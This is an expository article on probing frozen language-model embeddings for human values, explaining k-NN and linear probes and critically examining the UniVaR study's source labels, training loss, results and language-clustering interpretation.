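# Probing language-model embeddings for human values with nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers

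## Frozen embeddings, value taxonomies and the two kinds of probe

A text embedding is a vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers, that a language model computes for a piece of text. Researchers have begun to test whether embeddings carry information about human values, meaning what people hold to be important or desirable, such as security, tradition and personal freedom. The usual method is probing. A researcher uses an encoder (a model that turns text into a vector) to compute embeddings for a large set of labelled texts, then trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the embeddings. The embeddings are called frozen because the encoder's weights stay unchanged. If the probe does better than chance on texts it was not trained on, the embeddings contain information correlated with the labels.

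The meaning of a probe's accuracy depends on the labels it predicts. *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which compared ordinary encoders with UniVaR, the paper's own embedding, trained to represent values. The questions came from value taxonomies, which are lists or hierarchies of human values. The probe, however, predicted a source label (the paper's term is "value ID"), which combines the language model that wrote the answer with the language of the prompt. Other experiments use value categories, the entries of a taxonomy, as labels. High accuracy on one kind of label is not evidence of high accuracy on the other.

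*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) used an earlier method that did not require a trained classifier. It rewrote survey questions as sentences with a blank and compared the probabilities that a model assigned to opposite words in the blank, such as "important" and "unimportant".

### How a text becomes a vector

The encoder BERT, introduced at Google by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), is a convenient example for the rest. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token starts as the sum of three vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for its segment of the input. In the base version, twelve layers then revise these vectors. In every layer, attention mixes information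 from all the other tokens, to the left and to the right, into each token's vector, so the word "right" gets different vectors in "the right to vote" and "turn right". The base version produces 768 numbers per token.

A probe needs one vector per text, not one per token. The step that reduces many to one is pooling. Some researchers take the final vector of the classification token; others average the final vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$ of all $T$ tokens:

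$$x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

The choice matters with BERT because Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the classification token's vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning". They had trained it only for a side task, described below. The warning applies to anyone who freezes BERT and uses that vector.

The encoders in value-probing experiments have similar architectures and differ mainly in their training tasks. BERT learns mainly by predicting masked words. Training selects 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the originals well from the surrounding words. BERT also learns to judge whether two segments of text were neighbours in the source document. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) dropped this second task, drew a new mask each time a text came up, and increased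 the training text from 16 gigabytes to more than 160. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-R, which applies masked-word training to over two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, without translated pairs. None of these three encoders was trained to place the vector of one whole text near that of another.

Encoders can differ widely in how well their vectors work for nearest-neighbour search. *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) cites a test in which an encoder must find the English translation of a foreign sentence by looking for the closest vector. Across about three dozen languages, the large version of XLM-R succeeded 57.3% of the time. LASER, an older encoder trained on translations, reached 84.4%, and the paper's own encoder, LaBSE, reached 95.0%.

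LaBSE starts from masked-word training too, but then goes through contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes the others apart. For LaBSE a match is a sentence and its translation, and Feng and colleagues used six billion such pairs in a model that covers 109 languages. In a batch of $N$ pairs $(u_i, v_i)$, the core of the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}$$

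where $s$ measures the similarity of two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. The loss is small when each sentence is more similar to its own translation than to the other $N-1$ candidates. LaBSE also subtracts a margin of 0.3 from the score of the true pair, so that the translation has to win clearly. In an early version of the model the margin alone lifted average retrieval accuracy on United Nations documents from 66.7% to 86.9%, while masked-word pre-training alone left it where it was. Which texts end up as neighbours is, to a large extent, a product of the loss.

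*Nomic Embed* (Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same loss with cosine similarity, $s(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, but its pairs are mostly within English: questions and answers, titles and articles, paraphrases. Nussbaum and colleagues trained the encoder first on predicting masked words, then on about 235 million filtered pairs, and finally on 1.6 million cleaner ones. Which texts count as similar depends on the task. In their example, the closest text to "What is the capital of France?" is a rewording of the question if the task is paraphrase, but the sentence that Paris is the capital if the task is question answering. They therefore attach a prefix to each input that names the task.

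The name MPNet can refer to two models. *MPNet* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes the original, another word-prediction model, which predicts hidden tokens in a shuffled order so that each prediction can draw on the ones before it. In sentence-embedding work, the name refers to a later version with contrastive training on sentence pairs. Cahyawijaya and colleagues cite the original paper but list the model in one table as "MPNet v2", which suggests that they tested the later version. They also include GloVe, an older set of word vectors in which a word has the same vector in every context.

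These general encoders learned to predict words, match translations or match texts by subject, not to place texts close together because they express the same value. Any value information in their embeddings would be a by-product of that training.

### Four sources of value questions

To get texts that might reveal values, researchers need value-eliciting questions, whose answers should depend on the respondent's values. Cahyawijaya and colleagues took the questions for the test from four sources.

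The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR, measures the 19 values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's refined theory. Its items are short portraits of a person, and respondents mark how much the person is like them. One benevolence item describes someone who finds it important that friends and family can rely on him completely. The World Values Survey comes from political science and began in 1981. According to Arora and colleagues, its seventh wave covered 57 countries, with questions in 13 categories that range from happiness and religion to corruption and migration. In one long-standing item, respondents choose between saying that most people can be trusted and saying that one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. The GLOBE survey comes from research on leadership and organisations, and its respondents were managers. In a typical item, they rate how far their society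 stresses orderliness and consistency, even at the expense of experimentation and innovation.

These three are ordinary survey instruments. Social scientists wrote a fixed set of items for each one to measure a fixed set of dimensions. Large numbers of people have answered them, so a researcher can compare a model's answers with those of a human population.

ValuePrism starts from everyday situations. For each one, GPT-4 generated the values, rights and duties that might bear on it, without a fixed list of dimensions. For example, when a friend tells a joke that is not very funny, kindness is a reason to laugh anyway and honesty is a reason not to force a reaction. The dataset is pluralistic in that it records such competing considerations side by side without deciding which should take priority. Because a language model wrote the inventory of values and there were no respondents, there is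 no human distribution of answers to compare the results with.

Users would type few of these items to a chatbot, so Cahyawijaya and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, turn them into questions. The portrait of the reliable friend became a question about how important it is to the reader that friends and family can rely on them. This step is sensible, but a result "on PVQ-RR" is then a result on questions that a model derived from PVQ-RR, and the psychometric work supporting the original questionnaire does not automatically apply to them.

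### The two probes

Let $x$ be the frozen embedding of a new text, and let $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ be the training texts' embeddings with their labels. The k-NN probe, short for k-nearest-neighbour, finds the $k$ training vectors closest to $x$ and takes a vote. If $N_k(x)$ is the set of their indices, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if neighbour $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this procedure is learned. The researcher chooses $k$ and a distance, and the encoder's geometry does the rest. Cahyawijaya and colleagues set $k$ to 50. The usual distances are the Euclidean one and cosine. For vectors of length 1, such as LaBSE's, they rank neighbours identically, since $\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$.

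The linear probe computes one score per label, each a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant, and picks the largest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\,(Wx + b)_c$$

A linear probe's weights have to be learned. The scores $z = Wx + b$ become probabilities through $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}$, and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_{y_i}$ over the training texts. Devlin and colleagues put the same kind of layer on top of BERT for classification, but their training also changed BERT, whereas training a probe changes only $W$ and $b$. With 768 coordinates and 127 labels, roughly the size of the UniVaR test, $W$ and $b$ contain 97,663 adjustable numbers.

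A linear classifier on 768 coordinates can fit any two-way labelling of up to 769 vectors, even a random one, provided the vectors are in general position (no accidental alignments). Its accuracy on its training texts is therefore almost uninformative, and only its accuracy on texts held out from training counts as evidence.

The probes rely on different assumptions about how labels are arranged in the embedding space. The k-NN probe works only if a text's nearest neighbours, measured across all coordinates, mostly share its label. If the vectors vary much more with subject matter than with the label, a text's neighbours will share its subject rather than its label. Texts with the same label can form several distant clusters, and the probe will still classify them correctly as long as each cluster is large enough and contains few texts with other labels.

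A linear probe requires that, for any two labels $c$ and $c'$, a flat boundary separates most of the texts of one from most of the texts of the other, but texts with the same label need not be close together. The boundary is the set of points where $(w_c - w_{c'})\cdot x + b_c - b_{c'} = 0$, with $w_c$ the row of $W$ for label $c$. Training can put nearly all the weight on a direction in which the vectors hardly vary, and so recover a label that has almost no influence on distances. A label is harder for the linear probe when its texts are scattered across separate clusters. Suppose four clusters sit at the corners of a square, with one label at two opposite corners and another label at the other two. A k-NN probe classifies nearly all the texts correctly, while a straight line can get at most three of the four corners right.

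Neither probe is stronger in every case. One can detect value information in embeddings where the other detects little or none, as happens with BERT, RoBERTa and LaBSE in the UniVaR test.

### Scores and what to compare them with

Accuracy is the share of test texts for which the probe's first choice is correct. Accuracy@5 is the share for which the correct label is among the probe's five highest-scoring labels. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a reference point, and two are common. Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is $1/C$ with $C$ labels, or $5/C$ for accuracy@5. With 127 labels these are about 0.8% and 3.9%, so an accuracy of 10%, which would be poor on a yes-or-no task, is more than twelve times chance. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

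For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of texts with that label to which the probe assigns it, and the F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Suppose ten texts are labelled with value categories: six security, three tradition and one hedonism. Chance level is 33%. A probe that always predicts security reaches the majority baseline of 60% accuracy, though it has learned nothing from the embeddings. Its F1 is 0.75 for security and 0 for the other two labels, so its macro F1 is 0.25. A second probe labels four of the six security texts correctly and the other two as tradition. It labels two of the three tradition texts correctly and the third as security, and it labels the hedonism text correctly. Its accuracy is 70%, only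 ten percentage points above the baseline, but its macro F1 is about 0.77, compared with 0.25 for the first probe.

Some researchers instead report balanced accuracy, the average recall over the labels. In the example, the constant answer scores 33% on this measure and the second probe scores 78%. The majority baseline then equals chance level, which makes results easier to read when some labels have many more texts than others. Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe their figures as balanced in this way.

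### Three meanings of "encodes values"

A good score does not show what the embedding has captured. The phrase "encodes values" can refer to at least three claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

The weakest claim is that the embedding encodes the value topic of a text, such as tradition or security. Value topics have their own vocabulary (ancestors, customs, danger, police), so it would be surprising if a decent encoder failed to capture them.

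Two texts on the same topic can also take opposite stances, as in "We should keep our grandparents' customs" and "We should be free to drop our grandparents' customs". *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) collects items from 44 psychological inventories covering 453 value dimensions. It labels each item with the value it concerns and with 1 if the item endorses that value or −1 if it opposes it. A probe that predicts only the name of the value can be right every time without distinguishing endorsement from opposition.

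The most ambitious claim is about the author's values. A single text is weak evidence for these, since people and models can write about a value, or argue for it on request, without holding it themselves. Ren and colleagues therefore test a model's understanding of values separately from its own value orientation. They also found cases in which a model's rating of a statement on an agreement scale did not match its advice when the same item was presented as a user's question. Cahyawijaya and colleagues likewise hold that a single question and answer cannot represent all of a model's values.

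An example from Cahyawijaya and colleagues shows the difference between topic, stance and author. They asked ChatGPT whether to get vaccinated with an experimental product or hold off for now. Prompted in English, the model declined to give personal medical advice and referred the user to a health professional. Prompted in Chinese, it recommended that anyone eligible get vaccinated as soon as possible. The answers share a topic but differ in stance, a contrast the researchers read as freedom of choice against social responsibility. Both answers come from one model, but the researchers treat each combination of model and language as having its own values.

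That reading may be right, but a probe can predict the source label from any feature that distinguishes one author from another, whether or not that feature reflects the authors' values. For example, the English answer opens with "As an AI assistant". If ChatGPT uses that opening more often in English than in Chinese, a probe could separate the two from the disclaimer alone, regardless of what the answers imply about freedom or responsibility.

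## The UniVaR test: four value corpora and 127 source labels

Cahyawijaya and colleagues wanted an embedding in which the distance between two texts reflects a difference in the values of the models that wrote them. Nobody can check such an embedding directly, because there is no reliable record of the values of, say, ChatGPT prompted in Chinese. But the researchers knew exactly which answers it wrote, so they had the probes predict the source label of each answer, using UniVaR and seven general-purpose embeddings in turn.

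### One question, from survey item to labelled vector

Mixtral wrote most of the test questions. For PVQ-RR and ValuePrism, the researchers gave it the situation described in each item. For GLOBE, they composed a context from the item's sentence and its two opposing values. Their prompt template told Mixtral to ask whether "the speaker" should do the thing described. They kept World Values Survey items that were already questions unchanged. Most of the published samples sound like something a user might type, but one begins "Should the speaker implement a plan to kill everyone".

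Another sample question is whether to give all one's money to a noble cause, even if that means becoming poor. It went through five steps before reaching the probe.

1. NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta, translated the English question into the other languages of the study, which covers 25 in all.
2. Fifteen chat models answered it, each in the languages it supports. SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, received the English version and praised the donation as a noble gesture that shows concern for others. ChatGLM-3, a Chinese-English model, received the Chinese version. It described the decision as a personal choice and advised keeping a financial safety net.
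3. NLLB translated the Chinese question and answer back into English. The SeaLLM pair was in English already.
4. An encoder turned each English question-answer pair into one vector.
5. A probe had to predict "SeaLLM, English" for the first vector and "ChatGLM-3, Chinese" for the second.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues interpret the contrast between these two answers as social responsibility versus personal security, but the probe's labels include neither value. In their vaccination example, they associated social responsibility with the Chinese answer. If the labels were value categories, SeaLLM's English answer about money would be in the same class as ChatGPT's Chinese answer about vaccination. Because the labels are sources, the two answers are in different classes, and grouping them counts as an error.

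Translation quality varies widely by source language. The paper reprints NLLB's results on chrF++, which scores overlap with a human reference translation from 0 to 100. NLLB scores 71.3 when translating into English from Portuguese, 56.2 from Chinese and 33.9 from Quechua. The encoder may therefore receive a fairly poor English translation of an answer that ChatGPT gave in Quechua.

### Why the researchers chose source labels

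The reasoning starts from a formal picture of a language model. The model's parameters $\theta$ depend on two sets of factors, $\theta = \phi(\vartheta_{\text{value}}, \vartheta_{\text{other}})$. The first set determines the values that the model expresses, and the second determines everything else, such as wording, syntax and style. An ideal value embedding $Z$ would contain as much information as possible about $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$ and as little as possible about anything else:

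$$\max_Z \; I(\vartheta_{\text{value}}; Z) - H(Z)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $H$ is entropy, the total amount of information in $Z$. Nobody can observe $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$, so the researchers need an observable substitute for it before they can use the formula as a training objective or a test.

The UniVaR paper labels each text by its source, meaning the model and language that produced it. It assumes that each model has a distinct set of values, $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$, in each language, and therefore that everything ChatGPT wrote in English expresses the same values. To support this, it cites earlier work in which models gave different answers in different languages. It also cites evidence that prompts in a culture's dominant language usually bring a model's answers closer to that culture. A footnote adds that this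 does not guarantee an accurate picture of the culture, and that current models remain predominantly Anglocentric.

This working assumption is defensible but strong, and the test cannot confirm it because the scoring presupposes it. Mixtral and Nous Hermes Mixtral, for example, derive from the same base model and could quite possibly have exactly the same values in Italian. If they do, a perfect value embedding, which would ignore everything except values, could not tell their answers apart, and the test would penalise it. An embedding that also picked up one model's frequent use of numbered lists would score higher. Accuracy on source labels can therefore rise while an embedding becomes a worse measure of values.

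In the first version of the paper, Cahyawijaya and colleagues built the assumption into their definition of a value-eliciting question as one that models with different values answer differently. But two long answers from different chat models are almost never identical, whatever the question. The published version instead requires the answer to depend on $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$, which is closer to the intended meaning but harder to verify.

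### Counting the labels

The paper reports 127 model-language pairs, which puts chance level at 0.79% (the results table has 0.78%). The appendix lists the languages in which each model answered, but these add up to fewer than 127 pairs.

| Role in UniVaR's training | Models, with number of languages | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Aya 101 (12), BLOOMZ RLHF (8), Mixtral (5), Nous Hermes Mixtral (5), Mistral (5), SeaLLM (4), ChatGLM-3 (2), SOLAR (1) | 42 |
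| Unseen | ChatGPT (25), LLaMA 2 (16), Llama 3 (16), Command-R (10), JAIS (2), Yi (2), Maral (2) | 73 |

The listed pairs total 115, not 127. One of them, Aya in Turkish, involves a language missing from the paper's list of 25. The paper does not explain the other twelve labels. Perhaps the appendix omits some languages, or 127 comes from an earlier set of models. Chance accuracy would be 0.87% with 115 labels, compared with 0.79% with 127. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about which embeddings beat chance, but it makes calculations that depend on the exact number of labels less certain.

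The labels are also unevenly spread across languages. All fifteen models answered in English. Only ChatGPT answered in Thai, Malay, Tagalog, Haitian Creole, Quechua and Swahili, so a classifier can identify the source of those answers from the language alone.

### How UniVaR learned to group answers by source

UniVaR is a retrained version of Nomic Embed, with the same 137 million parameters. Its training questions came from a separate set of 87 values, which the researchers compiled from the work of Schwartz, the World Values Survey, and the value inventories of the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Geert Hofstede. GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios for each value, and Mixtral turned them into questions. The researchers removed irrelevant questions by hand, leaving 4,296. Mixtral then paraphrased each one four times, for a total of 21,480. One sample question is whether it is better to share the credit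 for a success or take it all oneself.

Eight of the fifteen models answered these questions. Putting 21,480 questions to each of 42 model-language pairs gives about 902,000 answers, which fits the paper's figure of roughly one million question-answer pairs. NLLB translated the non-English questions and answers into English, as in the test.

The training task uses "views", which are sets of one to $\lambda$ question-answer pairs from one source. The researchers trained four versions, with $\lambda$ equal to 1, 5, 20 and 80. They used sets because a single answer reveals little about a model's values. The first version of the paper compares views to photographs of one face from different angles. The encoder should learn what the photographs have in common and ignore the rest.

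For each of $B$ sources drawn in a batch, the encoder computes the embeddings of two views, $Z_1^{(i)}$ and $Z_2^{(i)}$. Training then minimises the InfoNCE loss:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\left(\text{sim}(Z_1^{(i)}, Z_2^{(i)})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\left(\text{sim}(Z_1^{(i)}, Z_2^{(j)})/\tau\right)}$$

This is LaBSE's loss without the margin, but with pairs of views in place of translations. UniVaR's training pulls answers from ChatGLM in Chinese towards other answers from ChatGLM in Chinese, whatever the questions were, and pushes them away from the answers of other sources. If the encoder could not distinguish the sources at all, the loss would be $\log B$, which is 4.16 for the batch size of 64 that the researchers used. (With 64 views and only 42 training sources, some of the competing views must come from the same source, and the formula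 as printed pushes those apart too. This weakens the training signal without reversing it.)

The link to the formal picture is that minimising InfoNCE raises a lower bound on the information that the two views' embeddings share:

$$I(Z_1; Z_2) \geq \log B - L_{\text{InfoNCE}}$$

The two views share everything that is constant across a source's answers, so the encoder can match them by a model's typical answer length, favourite phrases and habit of adding disclaimers as well as by its values. It would have to learn values only if the views had nothing else in common. The best possible encoder for this loss is one that identifies the source. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder will retain irrelevant information if the views share it. To limit this, they use translation into English and paraphrasing, and they tested for leftover style and translation effects with ordinary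 user questions and parliamentary speeches. These steps hide the original language, at least on the surface, but do little to remove a model's habits of composition, because only the questions are paraphrased.

The pairing does have one benefit, which is that it encourages the encoder to ignore subject matter. The two views usually contain different questions, so subject matter is of little help in matching them. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a method for making language models more sensitive to culture, uses different pairs. Its positive pairs are texts with similar meanings from the same cultural group, and its negative pairs come from different cultures. Its loss therefore rewards grouping texts by culture, whichever model or person wrote them.

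### Probe settings and what the paper leaves out

The k-NN probe used 50 neighbours. The researchers trained the linear probe for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) using the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.002 and a batch size of 512.

The paper does not give the number of test questions or answers in any of the four corpora, or explain how the researchers divided the answers between training and testing the probes. The README that Cahyawijaya and colleagues published with their code points to a folder of evaluation scripts but does not give these details either.

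How the answers are split between training and test data matters because each question has up to 115 answers, one from each source. If the researchers split them at random, nearly every test question also appeared in the training data with answers from other sources, so a good score would show that the probe can recognise a source on familiar questions. If they used a grouped split, which keeps all answers to a question in the same set, a good score would show that it can do so on new questions.

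Corpus size also matters, especially for the k-NN probe. PVQ-RR has only 57 items, so if Mixtral wrote one question for each, every source has at most 57 answers in that corpus, some of them reserved for testing. A vote among 50 neighbours would then nearly always include many answers from other sources, even in a very good embedding. Others could settle both points with a new run, because the weights of the $\lambda = 5$ version are public as *UniVaR-lambda-5* (2024), released by CAiRE, the researchers' centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

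### Results on the four corpora

The table gives the accuracy for source labels in per cent, with the k-NN probe first and the linear probe second. The UniVaR results are for the version with $\lambda = 5$, which did best on average.

| Corpus | BERT | RoBERTa | LaBSE | Nomic Embed | UniVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 1.15 / 8.57 | 1.36 / 7.82 | 2.44 / 9.97 | 0.51 / 6.19 | 21.10 / 19.14 |
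| PVQ-RR | 2.99 / 11.34 | 2.83 / 10.94 | 5.99 / 11.55 | 1.41 / 6.53 | 17.53 / 16.34 |
| GLOBE | 1.88 / 7.45 | 1.95 / 6.99 | 3.61 / 9.31 | 1.49 / 5.19 | 21.34 / 18.66 |
| ValuePrism | 1.11 / 14.92 | 1.39 / 14.51 | 4.08 / 16.20 | 0.71 / 10.52 | 21.51 / 20.55 |
| Mean | 1.78 / 10.57 | 1.88 / 10.06 | 4.03 / 11.76 | 1.03 / 7.11 | 20.37 / 18.67 |

The paper's headline figures are the unweighted means in the bottom row. For example, BERT's mean k-NN accuracy is (1.15 + 2.99 + 1.88 + 1.11) / 4 = 1.78. The same calculation reproduces the headline figures for every embedding in the paper. Each corpus therefore counts for a quarter of each mean, although ValuePrism is far larger than any of the questionnaires.

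Nomic Embed is the most informative comparison for UniVaR, because the two have the same architecture and UniVaR started from Nomic's weights. Training on source labels raised k-NN accuracy from 1.03%, barely above chance, to 20.37%, and linear accuracy from 7.11% to 18.67%. The improvement carried over to questions from outside the training set. The other encoders had no such training, so their lower scores are unsurprising.

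The size of UniVaR's lead depends on the measure. In their summary, the researchers cite a lead of about 15 percentage points in k-NN accuracy and 10 to 15 points in the linear probe's accuracy@10. UniVaR's accuracy@10 is 61.70%, compared with 47.48% for LaBSE, the best of the other embeddings, and about 8% for chance. In plain linear accuracy, UniVaR leads LaBSE by 7 points, and on ValuePrism by just over 4. UniVaR is the only embedding on which the k-NN probe beats the linear one.

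Every embedding in the paper has its highest linear-probe accuracy on ValuePrism, possibly because ValuePrism provided more training answers. A linear probe has close to 100,000 weights to learn here, so it should benefit from a larger corpus. This explanation is a guess without the corpus sizes.

The number of pairs per view, $\lambda$, made only a modest difference. K-NN accuracy was 18.68% for $\lambda = 1$, 20.37% for 5, 19.99% for 20 and 18.01% for 80. The researchers suspect that the versions with large views underfit single pairs, which are what the encoder receives in the test.

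Cahyawijaya and colleagues also considered whether UniVaR benefits from values that appear in both the training and the test questions. They name PVQ-RR and the World Values Survey as the corpora with the most overlap and describe GLOBE and ValuePrism as fairly distinct. GLOBE may be less distinct than they suggest, because the training values include two of its dimensions, performance orientation and humane orientation, and in an October 2024 preprint they still cited the GLOBE study among the sources of their training values. The scores suggest that the overlap hardly matters, since UniVaR does worst on PVQ-RR, despite its high overlap, and about equally well on the other three corpora. This is to be expected with source labels, because all sources answer questions about the same values, so the topic of a question does not reveal which source answered it.

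An overlap in sources could matter more, because the test includes the 42 sources from UniVaR's training as well as unseen ones, and the paper does not report accuracy separately for the two groups. Since the reported accuracy is an average over labels, 56% on the 42 training sources and zero on the other 73 would also give 20.37%. That split is unlikely, but the average alone does not show how well UniVaR identifies models that were not in its training data.

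### How far would the language alone go?

A source label has two parts, and a probe can get one right without the other. Suppose a probe always recognised the language of the prompt but had to guess the model. If $n_\ell$ sources share language $\ell$, it would be right for each of them with probability $1/n_\ell$. Averaged over $C$ labels in $L$ languages, its accuracy would be

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} n_\ell \cdot \frac{1}{n_\ell} = \frac{L}{C} = \frac{25}{127} \approx 19.7\%$$

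This is almost exactly UniVaR's score. Using the 115 listed pairs and counting Turkish as a 26th language would give 22.6%. By the same reasoning, a probe that always recognised the model and guessed the language would score 15/127, or 11.8%.

Some of UniVaR's correct answers probably come from telling models apart, not just from detecting the language. UniVaR evidently confuses languages fairly often, since its accuracy@5 is 45.75%, whereas a probe that always knew the language and chose five of its sources at random would reach about 74% on the 115 listed pairs. A breakdown of the errors would show the proportions, but the paper does not include one. Still, a probe could reach 20% accuracy without distinguishing any two models that answered in the same language.

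### The map of languages

The researchers' own map of the embeddings also suggests that they reflect language. The researchers computed UniVaR embeddings for the answers to the test questions and reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Each dot on the map is one question-answer pair. Answers in the same language tend to cluster even when different models wrote them, and the pattern is similar for all four corpora.

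Cahyawijaya and colleagues infer that the values a model expresses in a language come largely from that language's culture. They find Chinese, Japanese and Korean close together, which they attribute to shared Confucian and Buddhist values. German, French and Spanish form a European group, and Indonesian, Malay and Arabic form a group with Islamic values. English lies at some distance from the other Western European languages. The researchers compare this with the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges countries by their answers to the World Values Survey and also places English-speaking countries in a separate group. Aya and JAIS, which were trained on large amounts of translated text, give more similar answers across languages than the other models. On their conference poster, the researchers interpret this as a sign that such models reflect local cultures less.

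Some of this is quite good evidence that the embedding generalises. According to the list of models, UniVaR's training covered only twelve languages, which did not include Korean or Malay, so their positions on the map are not a direct result of training on those labels. Linguistic kinship also doesn't easily explain the third group, because Arabic is unrelated to Indonesian and Malay.

The cultural interpretation is less well supported. German, French and Spanish are related languages as well as neighbouring cultures, so either fact could explain why they are close. English is the only language whose answers were not machine-translated, which might be enough to set it apart. UMAP also preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances between clusters, so the gap between English and French on the map is weak evidence of how far apart they are in the full embedding. The paper compares its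 map with the Inglehart-Welzel map only visually and does not report a correlation between the distances on the two.

To connect distance with values more directly, the researchers present ten questions, each with a pair of answers. Five pairs come from sources that are far apart in the embedding and, in the researchers' reading, express contrasting values. The other five come from sources that are close together and share a value. In one of these close pairs, the question is whether to write a program that tracks a killer's IP address. ChatGPT in French warned that this could be illegal and suggested working with the authorities, while Nous Hermes Mixtral in German answered that there were better and more legal approaches. The researchers classify the shared value as the rule of law.

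But two pairs of sources appear in both lists. ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese are listed as distant for the question about vaccination and as close for a question about saving Adolf Hitler's life. SeaLLM in English and ChatGPT in Indonesian are distant when the question is about asking for help and close when it is about feeding the homeless. Perhaps the distances are between individual answers, not whole sources. If so, the examples illustrate that some nearby answers express similar values, but they don't support reading the distance between two languages on the map as a difference in values.

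The researchers also measured how the embedding changes when a model is trained further. They took Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained on English text, and trained it on pairs of answers to ValuePrism questions, with the Chinese answers preferred and the English ones rejected. ChatGLM and SeaLLM had written the answers in both languages. Before this training, the average UniVaR embedding of Phi-2's answers was 3.50 from the English reference point and 9.72 from the Chinese one. After 3,000 steps, the distances were 8.29 and 5.00. Some sample answers also changed in substance. Asked how important it was that friends and family could rely on it, Phi-2 first answered that it was not very important, and later that family and friends should help each other.

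UniVaR thus detected a change that the researchers had deliberately made. However, ChatGLM and SeaLLM were among the eight models used to train UniVaR, and this kind of preference training teaches a model to imitate the preferred answers, including their phrasing and structure. Phi-2 would have moved towards the Chinese reference point whether it had adopted the values in those answers, their style or some of each.

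## Why linear probes outscore nearest neighbours on BERT, RoBERTa and LaBSE

In the UniVaR test, the two probes score very differently on the same frozen vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and LaBSE. With BERT's embeddings, the k-NN probe picks the right source 1.78% of the time and the linear probe 10.57%, about six times as often. The linear probe is right about five times as often for RoBERTa and three times as often for LaBSE. With UniVaR's own embeddings, the k-NN probe is slightly more accurate, at 20.37% against 18.67%. These accuracies, like all the UniVaR figures below, are for predicting source labels.

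An embedding can clearly encode which source an answer came from and still place nearly every answer next to answers from other sources. In that case, the linear probe can recover the source but the k-NN probe cannot. An example with four points shows how this happens.

### Four points, two probes

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, one for topic and one for source. Two sources, X and Y, answer the same two questions. X's answers are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and Y's are at (0, 1) and (10, 1). Changing the question moves an answer by 10 units, and changing the source moves it by 1.

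The point (0, 0) is at distance 1 from (0, 1), 10 from (10, 0) and about 10.05 from (10, 1). If we leave out (0, 0) and classify it from the other three points, its nearest neighbour is Y's answer to the same question, so a 1-NN probe wrongly predicts Y. The same happens with each of the other points, so the probe scores 0%, where random guessing would average 50%. Using three neighbours doesn't help, because two of the three come from the wrong source.

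The linear probe here is the maximum-margin line, which separates the two labels with the widest possible gap. When (0, 0) is left out, the closest training points with different labels are (10, 0) and (10, 1). The line runs halfway between them, at source = 0.5, and puts (0, 0) on X's side. Leaving out any other point gives the same line, so the linear probe scores 100%.

The source coordinate accounts for only 1% of the total variance in this example (0.25 out of 25.25). The linear probe can still use it because it gives topic a weight of zero. The k-NN probe has no weights to adjust, so a change of topic adds a hundred times as much to the squared distance as a change of source.

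The same reasoning works with more coordinates. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a part that depends on the question $q$ and a part that depends on the source $m$, with the two parts at right angles. The squared distance between two answers is then

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 = \lVert t_q - t_{q'} \rVert^2 + \lVert s_m - s_{m'} \rVert^2$$

Suppose an answer's embedding is the sum of a source term and a question term. Its nearest neighbour will then share its source only if the training data contain a question so similar that the two question terms differ by less than the gap between sources. A linear probe doesn't need such a similar question. Real embeddings also vary with the details of each answer, which makes the task harder for both probes.

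### Neighbours that answer the same question

Topic probably strongly influences distances in the UniVaR test, because the encoder receives the question together with the answer. Up to 115 texts in a corpus contain the same question, apart from differences in translation.

Suppose the researchers trained on a random 80% of the texts. For a typical test answer, the training data would then include about 91 answers to the same question, all from other sources, assuming that each source answered each question once. If topic dominates the distances, the 50 nearest neighbours will all come from those 91 answers. Each will vote for a different wrong source, so the probe will be wrong however it breaks the tie.

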